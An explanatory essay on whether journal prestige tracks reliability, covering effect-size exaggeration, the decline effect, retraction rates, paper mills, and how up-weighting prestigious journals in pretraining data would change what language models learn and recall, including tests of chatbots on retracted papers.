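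Language Log summarized the result as showing that genetic association studies in more prestigious journals are less likely to replicate. This goes too far, because the bias score measures exaggeration, and an exaggerated association can still be real. The sample was also small and came from only three reviews in one field.

Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*. They collected 663 meta-analyses of links between a disease and a possible marker or risk factor, such as a gene variant, a brain measurement or a blood test. The 12 diseases included depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer. For each link, they found the first published study, including 110 that the meta-analyses had left out, and divided its effect by the pooled effect from the meta-analysis.

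First studies often greatly exaggerated effect sizes. In 256 cases, the first study and the meta-analysis both found a significant effect in the same direction. The first study's effect was more than 50% larger than the meta-analysis's in 150 of these cases, and more than twice as large in 97. The true exaggeration could be greater, since the meta-analyses probably include some inflated results.

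Impact factor explained little of this exaggeration. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues tested for a link in three broad areas (psychiatry, neurology and other diseases) and in eight subgroups. They found a positive link in only three subgroups: genetic studies in psychiatry (r² = 0.06), genetic studies in neurology (r² = 0.06), and non-genetic studies of the other diseases (r² = 0.11). None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for 11 tests. When they used a rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, they found no significant link in any group, so a few very inflated studies may have produced the positive results. But they also found no case where journals with higher impact factors had less inflation.

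The order of publication may explain the contrast with Munafò's result. Munafò's team compared all studies of a link, early and late, while Dumas-Mallet and colleagues compared only first studies. If first studies are more exaggerated and also tend to appear in better journals, comparing all studies will make prestige look more harmful than it is.

Whether a first finding replicated depended far more on the kind of research than on the journal. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a significant first result as replicated if the meta-analysis was also significant in the same direction and the first effect was no more than twice the pooled effect. By this standard, 38 of 45 cognitive and behavioural findings in psychiatry replicated, but only 3 of 46 genetic ones did. A developer assessing the *Nature* paper on depression would learn more from its field than from the journal's name.

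### Strong first results and weaker follow-ups

*Deep impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) describes a common pattern in which a paper in a high-ranking journal reports a large effect, and later papers in lower-ranked journals find a weaker effect or none. Its example is a supposed link between alcoholism and DRD2, a gene for a dopamine receptor. The reported odds ratios shrank over the years, and the early, larger ones appeared in journals with higher impact factors.

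Researchers call this the decline effect, although the true effect usually hasn't changed. Selection can produce this pattern even if every team is honest. The first team needs a striking positive result to get into a good journal. Once the link is famous, a failure to find it is also worth publishing, so later estimates are selected less strongly. Later studies are often bigger too. In all eight of Dumas-Mallet and colleagues' subgroups, the first studies had fewer patients than the average later study.

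A more dramatic case comes from marine biology, where several papers in prestigious journals reported in 2009 and 2010 that ocean acidification severely disrupts the behaviour of reef fish. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 studies on the subject in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification*. They measured effects as the logarithm of the ratio between the fish in acidified water and the controls, ignoring direction. The average was above 5 in the first two years, or a roughly 150-fold difference, and below 0.5 after 2015. The largest effects appeared in high-impact journals, and other researchers cited those papers more. Of the 15 studies with an average effect above 1, 13 averaged fewer than 30 fish per treatment.

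The trend persisted when Clements and colleagues looked only at warm-water species, only at responses to smell or only at larvae, so a shift towards less sensitive fish or behaviours doesn't seem to explain it. But they no longer saw a decline between 2012 and 2019 when they removed the 41 studies that involved the lead investigators of the first papers. Other scientists have questioned the validity of some of those investigators' work. The case is therefore a poor example of journals selecting among honest results, and Clements and colleagues accept that small samples and selective publication can't fully account for the decline. It still shows that prestigious journals can publish greatly exaggerated figures and that these can dominate a field's citations for a decade.

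For a developer, the trouble with this sequence is that a prestige weight would favour the first figure over the later corrections.

### Larger tests in economics

The largest direct test of journal rank comes from economics. Slichter and Tran (2025), in *Do Better Journals Publish Better Estimates?*, gathered 14,387 estimates from 871 papers on 24 questions, such as how the minimum wage affects teenage employment and how beer prices affect demand. They compared estimates at the rank of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the top journal in their data, with estimates at the rank of the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review*, a reputable but lower-ranked journal.

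Nobody knows the true answers to these questions, so Slichter and Tran compared the distributions of estimates that different tiers of journals published on each one. If two tiers have the same distribution, they are equally close to the truth, wherever it lies, and Slichter and Tran found that the distributions were roughly the same. Even when they assumed that the top tier was right on average, a random estimate from it was closer to the truth than one from the middle tier only 51% of the time (95% interval 40% to 62%). The figure was 47% with outliers removed and 53% when they ranked the estimates instead of using their raw values.

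They also compared the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. In the main analysis, it was 1.10 times as large for the middle tier. If the true value were 3, this would be like the difference between estimates of 3.20 and 3.21. The interval is wide, from 0.49 to 2.48, because a few extreme estimates have a lot of influence. Without outliers, the ratio was 0.77, which slightly favours the middle tier.

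Slichter and Tran also tested whether top journals look no better only because they publish earlier, when a field's methods are cruder. Papers in higher-ranked journals did tend to come somewhat earlier, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. Slichter and Tran suggest that much of the variation between estimates may come from things reviewers rarely see, such as coding errors and arbitrary choices in cleaning the data. They found little evidence that top journals look no better because they prefer surprising results, though they acknowledge that surprise is hard to measure.

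Both tiers could exaggerate effects even if they are equally accurate. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, examined 159 areas of economics and concluded that nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated. Slichter and Tran's comparison also provides little evidence about obscure journals, because they gave every journal outside the top 500 the same rank.

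Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Selective and (mis)leading economics journals* that 56% of the significant results in 31 leading economics journals became significant through some kind of selection, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. The share was 66% in the top five journals. Slichter and Tran cite an earlier study that found no such gap between the top five and the journals just below them.

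*Credibility in Economics*, a critical reanalysis by Replication Index, confirms that there is a lot of selection but disputes Askarov and colleagues' inference that significant results are about as likely to be misleading as not. Results that owe their significance to selection may be inflated estimates of real effects rather than false positives. Under the reanalysis's own statistical model, at most about 14% of the significant results are false positives, and about 70% would be significant again in an exact repeat. If that is right, a language model trained on economics papers would learn mostly real effects, but many of its figures would be too large.

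### Clinical trials and other fields

In medicine, the evidence tends to favour prestigious journals. *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor are closer to "truth"* (Heidenreich, Eisemann and colleagues, 2023) compared randomised trials with the pooled results of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Trials in higher-impact journals came closer to the pooled results, after adjusting for the relative size of each trial. Similarly, da Costa and colleagues found no sign of inflation in highly cited clinical studies.

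Sample size may explain some of the difference between fields. In psychiatric genetics, higher-ranked journals published smaller studies and more exaggerated effects. In trials of back pain treatments, higher-ranked journals published larger studies, and *The effect of journal impact factor, reporting conflicts, and reporting funding sources* finds no link between impact factor and the average effect. Effects varied much more in low-impact journals, probably because their trials were smaller. In experiments on fear in rodents, impact factor was unrelated to either statistical power (r = 0.05) or effect size (r = −0.05), according to *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature*. Sample size can't explain all of the difference, however, because Heidenreich and colleagues had already adjusted for it.

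Reviews of single topics have found opposite patterns. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior*, a meta-analysis of how people infer someone's character from their actions, finds somewhat larger effects in higher-impact journals and in earlier reports. *Letting Work What Works* (2025), on preventing youth crime in the Netherlands, finds larger effects in lower-impact journals and in more recent studies. Neither pattern proves exaggeration, because the studies with larger effects may have used stronger interventions or better measures.

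### The right direction with the wrong number

Statisticians distinguish sign errors, where an estimate points in the wrong direction, from magnitude errors, where its size is wrong. Selection among small studies of a real effect produces mostly magnitude errors. In the example with 50 people per group, about 99% of significant results would point in the right direction, but the positive ones would average two and a half times the true effect. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 262 cases where both the first study and the meta-analysis were significant. The first study pointed the wrong way in only 6 of these cases, but reported an effect more than twice the pooled one in 97.

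The usual test of replication is whether a second study finds a significant result in the same direction, which does not detect exaggerated effect sizes. If the original paper reported an effect of 0.50 but the true effect was 0.2, a second team that repeated the experiment with 500 people per group would have an 89% chance of a significant positive result, and the original would then count as replicated. Exaggeration can also make a real effect look false. A team that believed the 0.50 figure and wanted 80% power would recruit 64 people per group, which would give it only about a 20% chance of detecting the true effect.

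This matters when a user asks a language model for a number. Suppose the gene variant in the *Nature* paper raises the risk of depression by 10% instead of doubling it. If 15 in 100 people without the variant become depressed, the true figure for people with it is 16 or 17 in 100. A model that had learned the published result would be right that the variant raises the risk, but would give the figure as 30 in 100.

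## Retractions, fraud and low-quality journals

A retraction usually means something was seriously wrong with a paper, and some prestigious journals retract an unusually large share of what they publish. But the businesses that mass-produce fake research mostly publish in less famous journals. So even a developer who saw no reason to favour *Nature* over a good specialist journal might want to use journal rank to keep the worst journals out of the corpus.

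### The retraction index

In 2011, the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a "retraction index" for journals. Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011), a post on a blog that tracks retractions, explains how they calculated it:

retraction index = 1,000 × retractions / published articles with abstracts.

Fang and Casadevall counted retractions between 2001 and 2010 in 17 journals, mainly in biology and medicine, with impact factors from 2 to 53.5. They gave each journal a retraction index, the number of retractions per 1,000 articles, and found that it rose with impact factor (p < 0.0001). They suggested that pressure to present a neat story tempts researchers to hide awkward results, manipulate images or commit fraud. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013), which used the large citation database Web of Science, also reports the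 highest retraction rates among top journals.

Closer scrutiny of prestigious papers could explain the pattern, as with the fruit-fly claims. Brembs replies that extra readers should also produce extra citations, but journal rank explains just under 80% of the variance in retractions and only about 20% of the variance in citations. Brembs therefore concludes that scrutiny probably plays a minor role.

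This comparison doesn't work, because one figure describes journals and the other describes single papers. Brembs and colleagues calculated the retraction figure, 0.77, from the retraction rates of Fang and Casadevall's 17 journals. Each rate is an average over many papers, which removes most of the random variation. The citation figure measures how well a journal's rank predicts the citations of individual papers, which vary widely within any journal. Impact factor would explain nearly all of the variance in journals' average citations, because it is an average of citations.

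For the same reason, a journal's rank can be a poor guide to whether a particular paper will be retracted, despite the 0.8. Suppose half of all papers appear in journals that retract 2 papers per 1,000, and half in journals that retract 0.5 per 1,000. The journal then explains less than 0.05% of the variation in whether papers are retracted, and even in the worse group, 998 of every 1,000 papers are not retracted.

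Brembs also considers retractions nearly useless for comparing how reliable journals are, partly because they cover so little of the literature. The 2018 estimate of 0.05% still looks about right for some fields. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* counts 292 retractions among 679,874 papers from 2014 to 2024, or 0.043%.

The other reason is that a retraction requires someone to find the fault and report it, and an editor to act. Most retracted papers come from low-ranked journals, so people do pursue errors there, but they may not search as hard as they do in top journals. In a comment under the Retraction Watch post, Fang accepted that closer scrutiny and stronger incentives for misconduct probably both contribute to the higher retraction rates in top journals.

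### Fields where the pattern is weaker

Later work in medicine did not clearly confirm the link. Nagella and Madhugiri (2020), in *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics*, calculated the index for three groups of journals from 2010 to 2020. They found no significant correlation with impact factor in any group.

| Group | Journals | Retractions | Median retractions per 1,000 papers | Rank correlation with impact factor |
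|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 32 | 334 | 2.59 | 0.14 |
| Neurosurgery | 23 | 57 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| High-impact clinical journals | 41 | 192 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

However, all three correlations are positive, and the groups are too small to rule out a moderate link. Twelve of the 23 neurosurgery journals had exactly one retraction. When Nagella and Madhugiri adjusted for the number of papers and the h-index, they found that a higher impact factor predicted a higher retraction rate in neurosurgery. Among the high-impact journals, the retraction rate rose with the h-index (correlation 0.47).

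The two studies also used different denominators, as Fang and Casadevall counted only articles with abstracts, while Nagella and Madhugiri counted every indexed item. Large medical journals publish many letters and news items, which they rarely need to retract, so counting every item lowers their scores. This may partly explain why the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with an impact factor of about 75, scored only 0.59.

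One or two people can greatly raise a journal's retraction index. The *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* had one of the highest rates in the group, at 17.4 per 1,000, but Yoshitaka Fujii wrote 34 of its 39 retracted papers and Joachim Boldt wrote the other five. A high index can therefore result from a serial fraudster favouring a journal, in which case it is weak evidence about the journal's other papers.

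In *Comprehensive Analysis of Retracted Publications in Dentistry*, Samuel, Cherian and Thomas (2020) reviewed 198 retracted papers and report that 89% of retractions came from journals with impact factors below 4. This doesn't establish whether dentistry contradicts Fang and Casadevall's finding, because it is a share of retractions, not a retraction rate, and Samuel and colleagues don't give the total number of papers in each group. If the lower-ranked journals published 95% of all dentistry papers, their retraction rate would be less than half that of the higher-ranked journals, but if they published 80%, it would be about twice as high.

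Plagiarism was the most common reason for these retractions, at about 38%. A plagiarised paper can be accurate, so even a reliable count of retractions would be a flawed measure of how many false claims a journal publishes.

### Paper mills and predatory journals

Much of the recent growth in retractions comes from organised fraud. Businesses called paper mills sell fabricated or very poor papers to researchers who need publications. Some mills work with brokers, who can guarantee publication in certain journals. Predatory journals make this easier because they publish what authors pay for without checking its quality.

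Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, collected 32,786 papers that other investigators had linked to paper mills. Investigators typically find such papers by looking for content that unrelated papers shouldn't share, such as the same image or nearly the same text. The number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of this growth, but they think most mill papers remain undetected.

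Journals had retracted only 8,589 (29%) of the 29,956 suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a large open database. The researchers expect that only about a quarter of suspected papers will ever be retracted, presumably because new ones are appearing faster than journals deal with old ones.

A few editors can let many bad papers into a journal. Richardson and colleagues studied *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper, and identified 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the total. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. The gap is partly due to how the editors were selected, because a high number of retractions was one reason for flagging them. However, 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and some had sent most of their own submissions to one another.

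Richardson and colleagues also tracked a company called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Of the 188 journals ARDA listed over the years, 17 appear to be hijacked, meaning they were once legitimate but a mill has taken control of them.

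When Scopus, another large citation database, dropped some of these journals, ARDA replaced them with new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping". A developer relying on last year's list of bad journals would miss the replacements.

Publishers increasingly retract paper-mill articles in bulk. In 2023, most retractions came in batches of more than ten. This makes the retraction index even harder to interpret, because a journal's retraction rate can jump when its publisher investigates and stays low if the publisher never does.

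The number of retracted papers is now large but uncertain. Retraction Watch's database contained 47,387 retraction records in March 2024. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, merged that database with Scopus's list in August 2024 and counted 56,705 papers. Their count includes some papers that journals had only corrected or flagged, so the difference between the two figures isn't the number of new retractions in those five months.

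Fraud is also far more common in some subjects than in others. Richardson and colleagues compared several similar areas of RNA biology. Corrections were about equally common in all the areas, at 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, which suggests that scientists check papers in each area about equally often. But retractions ranged from about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% of papers on microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and cancer. An average retraction rate for all of science would be badly misleading for a question about microRNAs and cancer.

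### Excluding the worst journals

Prestige could still help a developer if it identified the worst journals, even if it couldn't rank the good ones, and this use of journal rank is easier to defend. Dougherty and Horne's results on misreported significance tests would support a low cut-off, at an impact factor of about 2, with every journal above it weighted equally.

Retracted papers are not concentrated in the journals with the lowest impact factors. *Investigate the relationship between the retraction reasons and the quality of methodology*, a survey of retracted systematic reviews, finds about 16% of them in journals with an impact factor of 2 or less and 68% in journals between 2 and 4. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reports a median impact factor of 3.1 for 108 retracted studies. In *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews*, 36% of 1,396 retracted papers came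 from journals in the top quarter by impact factor.

The best targets for paper mills are journals that are respectable enough to count but easy enough to get into. Many universities and hospitals give researchers credit only for papers in journals that the major databases list, so a paper in an obviously worthless journal is of little use to a mill's customer. A paper in *Nature* would count, but it is very hard to arrange.

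An impact factor cut-off of 2 would have missed most of the retracted systematic reviews. A cut-off of 4 would have caught about 84% of them, but in many fields it would also remove most of the honest work, including many of the follow-up studies that correct inflated first results.

The choice of prestige score also affects how many retracted papers a filter removes. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* sorts 335 retracted papers about AI into quartiles by journal rank. Excluding the bottom quartile would have removed only one of them, while 94 were in the top quartile. Excluding journals that reported no impact factor would have removed 146, along with whatever sound work those journals published.

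These counts can't show that the lowest-ranked journals are sound, because predatory journals have little reason to retract anything and few scientists read them closely enough to complain. A developer could reasonably exclude predatory journals because they do no quality control, even without evidence from retractions.

A list of journals that the major databases have dropped would identify such journals more directly than impact factor does. Of the 39 journals in Scopus that ARDA listed in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of all its journals. But the databases drop too few journals to stop the mills. Scopus and Web of Science each drop around a hundred a year, while about ten times as many publish suspected mill papers. Richardson and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of suspected mill papers will ever be in a dropped journal. If mill papers made up 2% of a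 corpus, removing the dropped journals would reduce that share to about 1.8%.

Giving extra weight to the best journals would do even less. In the example at the start, a weight of 3 on one group of journals cut everything else from 98% to 94% of the training tokens. Even if the favoured journals contained no mill papers, the share of mill papers in the training text would fall only from 2% to 1.92%. A developer worried about fraud would do better to look for fraudulent papers directly than to give *Nature* extra weight.

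### What models do with retracted papers

Fraudulent papers would matter less if models recognised the ones that journals have already retracted. Thelwall and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted, corrected or flagged these papers, or critics had seriously questioned them. The researchers gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the paper's quality from one to four stars, the scale that British universities use.

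None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or any other relevant problem. Almost three-quarters of the papers received average scores between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Timing explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after the model's training data ended.

Thelwall and colleagues also showed, by accident, that the model could respond to a retraction notice in the prompt. For two further papers, they had submitted the notice instead of the abstract, and the model's scores for these averaged about one star.

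In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. The model called the claim true or probably true in 44% of its answers, consistent with research in another 10%, partly true in 13%, and false in only 1%. In all ten answers, it endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil supporting the claim was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more cautious about claims concerning COVID-19.

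A retracted claim can still be true, so not all of these answers were wrong. Thelwall and colleagues also didn't ask about claims from papers in good standing, so we can't tell whether the model was more cautious about retracted work. If it had endorsed 95% of the claims in good standing, its 67% rate for retracted claims would show some caution.

The first test included no question about retraction, so the model might have had the information without reporting it. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly whether 161 of the same high-profile papers had been retracted. The models ran without internet access, and all the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%,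 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 12%.

All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guessing at those rates would produce less than one such match on average, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. When Thelwall tested the models on 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted, only 0.1% of the usable answers wrongly described a paper as retracted. So the models had learned about some retractions, but usually could not connect a retraction to the paper's title and abstract. Their "no" answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the prompt, which suggests that they weren't drawing on what they had learned in training.

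Chatbots wrongly flag papers as retracted much more often when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by the anaesthesia researcher Joachim Boldt, and others by unrelated people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of the researcher's valid papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. The chatbots may have partly learned to associate retraction with the name instead of with particular papers.

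Commercial tools did somewhat better in 2025 but were still unreliable. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers, and Claude did so for seven. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Newer models may do better, especially if they look up a paper before answering, but a web search doesn't correct what a model learned in pretraining.

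### Why the notice may not reach the corpus

One reason is the delay between publication and retraction, which averaged 33 months in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013). If a paper came out in March 2023 and was retracted after the average delay, the retraction would come in December 2025. A model whose corpus was collected in mid-2024 would train on the paper but not the retraction notice.

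Delay can't explain the failures in Thelwall's second study, because journals had retracted all of those papers well before the models' training data ended. The way journals publish retraction notices probably matters too. Thelwall and colleagues point out that some journals issue the notice as a separate document with its own identifier. A link connects the notice to the paper for human readers, but in pretraining the two may be unrelated passages that the model processes at different times. The notice may also not repeat the paper's main claim. A model could therefore learn that a journal retracted a paper with a certain title without becoming any less likely to generate the claim that green coffee extract reduces obesity.

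Even when a journal marks a paper as retracted, unmarked copies remain elsewhere. Samuel and colleagues found such copies for 34% of the retracted dentistry papers they studied. Developers usually remove near-duplicates from a corpus and may keep the unmarked copy. A "RETRACTED" watermark can also disappear when software extracts the text from a file.

Prestigious journals do not always mark retractions completely. *Science* retracted a paper in 2007, two years after publication. According to *Self-correction in science*, the paper's web page was still not marked as retracted in October 2022, although the downloadable file was. A developer who collected only the web page could not have told from it that the paper had been retracted.

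Other papers also keep repeating the claim. Scientists cited the *Science* paper 232 times before it was retracted and 1,192 times afterwards, very often without mentioning the retraction. In pharmacy, systematic reviews cited 283 retracted papers 1,096 times. Deleting a retracted paper from the corpus would leave the citations to it in place.

Weighting by prestige would not correct the imbalance between a retracted paper and its much shorter retraction notice. The notice usually appears in the same journal, so both would receive the same weight. If the paper were 8,000 tokens long and the notice 200, then with a weight of 5 the model would train on 40,000 tokens of the paper and 1,000 tokens of the notice.

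## How a source weight changes what a model learns

A weight of 5 makes a model train on each paper from a favoured journal five times, but this doesn't make the paper five times as influential. The effect depends on how much of the corpus comes from favoured journals, how much the model learns from repetition, and what other documents say about the paper's claims.

### The arithmetic of a weight

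Suppose that a source makes up a share *s* of the corpus, and that the model trains on it *w* times for every time it trains on the rest. The source's share of the training tokens becomes

ws / (ws + 1 − s).

The opening example multiplied the share by the weight, so a weight of 3 took a group of journals from 2% to 6%. The formula gives 5.8%, because the extra copies also enlarge the total. The difference is trivial for small sources but not for large ones. For a source that fills half the corpus, a weight of 5 gives 83% of the training tokens under the formula, while multiplying would give an impossible 250%.

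The extra readings also lengthen training or displace other text. If the source makes up 10% of the corpus and has a weight of 5, the total amount of training text grows by 40%. The developer can train for 40% longer, or keep the original length and skip about 29% of the text from other sources.

Three illustrations, with assumed numbers, show what a weight of 5 can do.

In the first example, top journals publish 10% of all papers, and half of the findings in the other journals replicate, roughly the rate in the SCORE project. The weight raises the top journals' share of the training papers from 10% to 36%. If their findings replicate 5 points more often than the rest, the average replication rate in the training text rises by about 1.3 points, from 50.5% to 51.8%. If they replicate 5 points less often, the average falls by the same amount. Even removing all the other journals would add only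 4.5 points if the top journals' findings replicate more often. Ten percent is a high estimate if only the most famous journals count. At 6%, the share that *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had in the fruit-fly survey, the weight would change the average by 0.9 points.

A weight can have a much larger effect on a single dispute. In the second illustration, one paper in a top journal makes a false claim and four papers in lesser journals contradict it. The weight raises the false claim's share of the mentions from 20% to 56%. If the top paper were right and the other four wrong, the weight would raise the true claim's share by the same amount.

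The third illustration concerns the whole corpus, which also includes web pages, books and computer code. If papers from top journals make up 0.2% of all tokens, the weight raises their share to about 1%. The assumed 0.2% is plausible because the PubMed abstracts that Laï-king and Paroubek ranked came to 15.9 billion tokens, which would be 0.16% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. That count includes abstracts from every kind of journal but excludes full texts, which would add to it. A developer starting from 0.2% would need a weight of about 55 to give top journals 10% of the training tokens.

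### What rereading is worth

Unless the developer can find more papers from the favoured journals, a higher weight means training on the same ones again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly such repetition stops helping. They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. One model with 8.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a similar model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

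From these runs they fitted a formula for the value of repeats. Applied to a source that a model reads *w* times, it gives a value, in passes over fresh text, of

1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(w − 1)/15)).

Five readings of the same text are worth about 4.5 readings of new text, but 16 are worth only about 10.5, and no number of repeated readings is worth more than 16. The table combines these values with the share formula.

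| Weight | New share, starting from 0.2% | New share, starting from 10% | Value of the readings, in fresh passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 36% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 64% | 10.5 |
| 55 | 9.9% | 86% | 15.6 |

Weighting top journals by 55 would give them a tenth of the training tokens, but the model would learn very little from most of those tokens.

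Newer experiments found less value in repeated text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models of up to 2 billion parameters. A second reading was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. But in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five readings. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that would take about 25 readings. Part of the reason for the difference is that repeats can never do harm under the older formula. In about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than if it had read the same text once.

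The lower limit may be too strict for commercial models. It rose to about ten readings at 300 tokens per parameter, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens has 1,250 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong also left out weight decay, a common technique that reduces the harm from repetition. On either account, a weight of 5 looks safe and one of 50 looks wasteful at best.

Most of these runs repeated an entire corpus, whereas a prestige weight repeats a small part of one. Chai and Xiong also tested this case by drawing half of the training tokens from a subset. Showing the subset twice barely raised the loss (by at most 0.004 bits per byte), and showing it eight times raised it by 0.022 to 0.034. For the same total number of repeats, concentrating them on fewer documents, as a prestige weight does, was slightly worse. Timing mattered much more, since training on each block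 of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. A developer who wants to train a model on a *Nature* paper five times should therefore spread the repeats across the whole run.

The best weight also depends on how long training lasts. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 120 million tokens of PubMed abstracts with ordinary web text and looked for the mixture that best predicted abstracts the model had not seen. The best share of abstracts fell as training got longer, because a longer run repeats the small collection more times. For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share was 70 percentage points lower in the full run than in a trial one-sixteenth as long, so it was at most 30% of the tokens, even though predicting abstracts was the only goal.

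Developers often choose mixtures in short trials because long runs are expensive. A developer who chose a prestige weight that way would probably set it too high. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues shrink every source in the trial by the same factor, so that the model trains on each abstract as many times as it will in the full run. This reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

### How a model acquires a fact

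Loss is an average over all the words in a text, so it can improve without the model learning a paper's main claim. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts instead. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the model could not have been trained on them before. Then they resumed training OLMo, a model with public training data, and mixed the passages into the usual text. After every training step, they checked the probability the model assigned to the right phrase in sentences about each passage.

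The probability jumped whenever the model trained on a passage, then sank as it trained on other text. The next exposure added to what remained of the gain. Forgetting was fast at first and slower later, and the retained share of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but having already trained on more text did not increase the gain.

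The most useful experiment for understanding prestige weighting compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases, each shown 100 steps apart. The copies produced larger immediate gains, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were about the same. Training repeatedly on one paper can thus teach a model a claim about as well as training on several versions of it, at least for a while. Chang, Park and colleagues expect that copies shown close together would also make a model more likely to recite the original wording than to apply the fact elsewhere.

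They also propose a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures beyond which the model forgets each one before the next arrives and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They inferred the threshold by extending their forgetting curves, so it is uncertain, but it suggests a limit on what weighting can do. Their ten exposures all fell within about 1,000 steps, while five readings of a paper scattered across a full training run would be much further apart. If no other document repeats the paper's claim, a weight of 5 may not be enough for the model to learn it. Weighting is most likely to help with claims that the model already sees almost often enough to learn.

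### More documents, better recall

Models outside the laboratory also recall facts better when more documents state them. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models' accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant person or thing. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same pattern in several languages, using six snapshots of OLMo taken during training. The link appeared early in training, which suggests that models learn common facts first.

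*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recall the scientific literature. It asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers by whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 papers.

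Across 16 of the models, model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. The fitted curve gives a rough idea of what a weight might achieve. Five times as many papers on a topic would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.58, the same gain as from a model with 1.65 times as many parameters. Scores already very low or very high would move less. Training on each paper five times may not have the same effect as training on five times as many papers, because new papers add new facts as well as reinforcing old ones. Smith and colleagues also only observed finished models, so they can't rule out that something else about well-studied topics makes them easier to recall.

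A reference is simpler to learn than a finding. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tested whether two models could learn the claims of papers published after the models' training data ended. The models received the abstracts in one of five ways, then judged whether a claim matched a paper with a given title and produced a matching claim themselves. An answer counted only if it was correct and confident. On computer science papers, the best methods on average taught the models 71.7% of the new claims and preserved 85.9% of the old ones.

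Source weighting would probably do worse than this. The strongest methods either put the abstract in the prompt or added practice questions and answers. Further training on the abstracts alone, which is closest to what a weight does, was not among them. The test also defined a correct answer as one that agreed with the paper, so a model could get full marks for learning a false claim.

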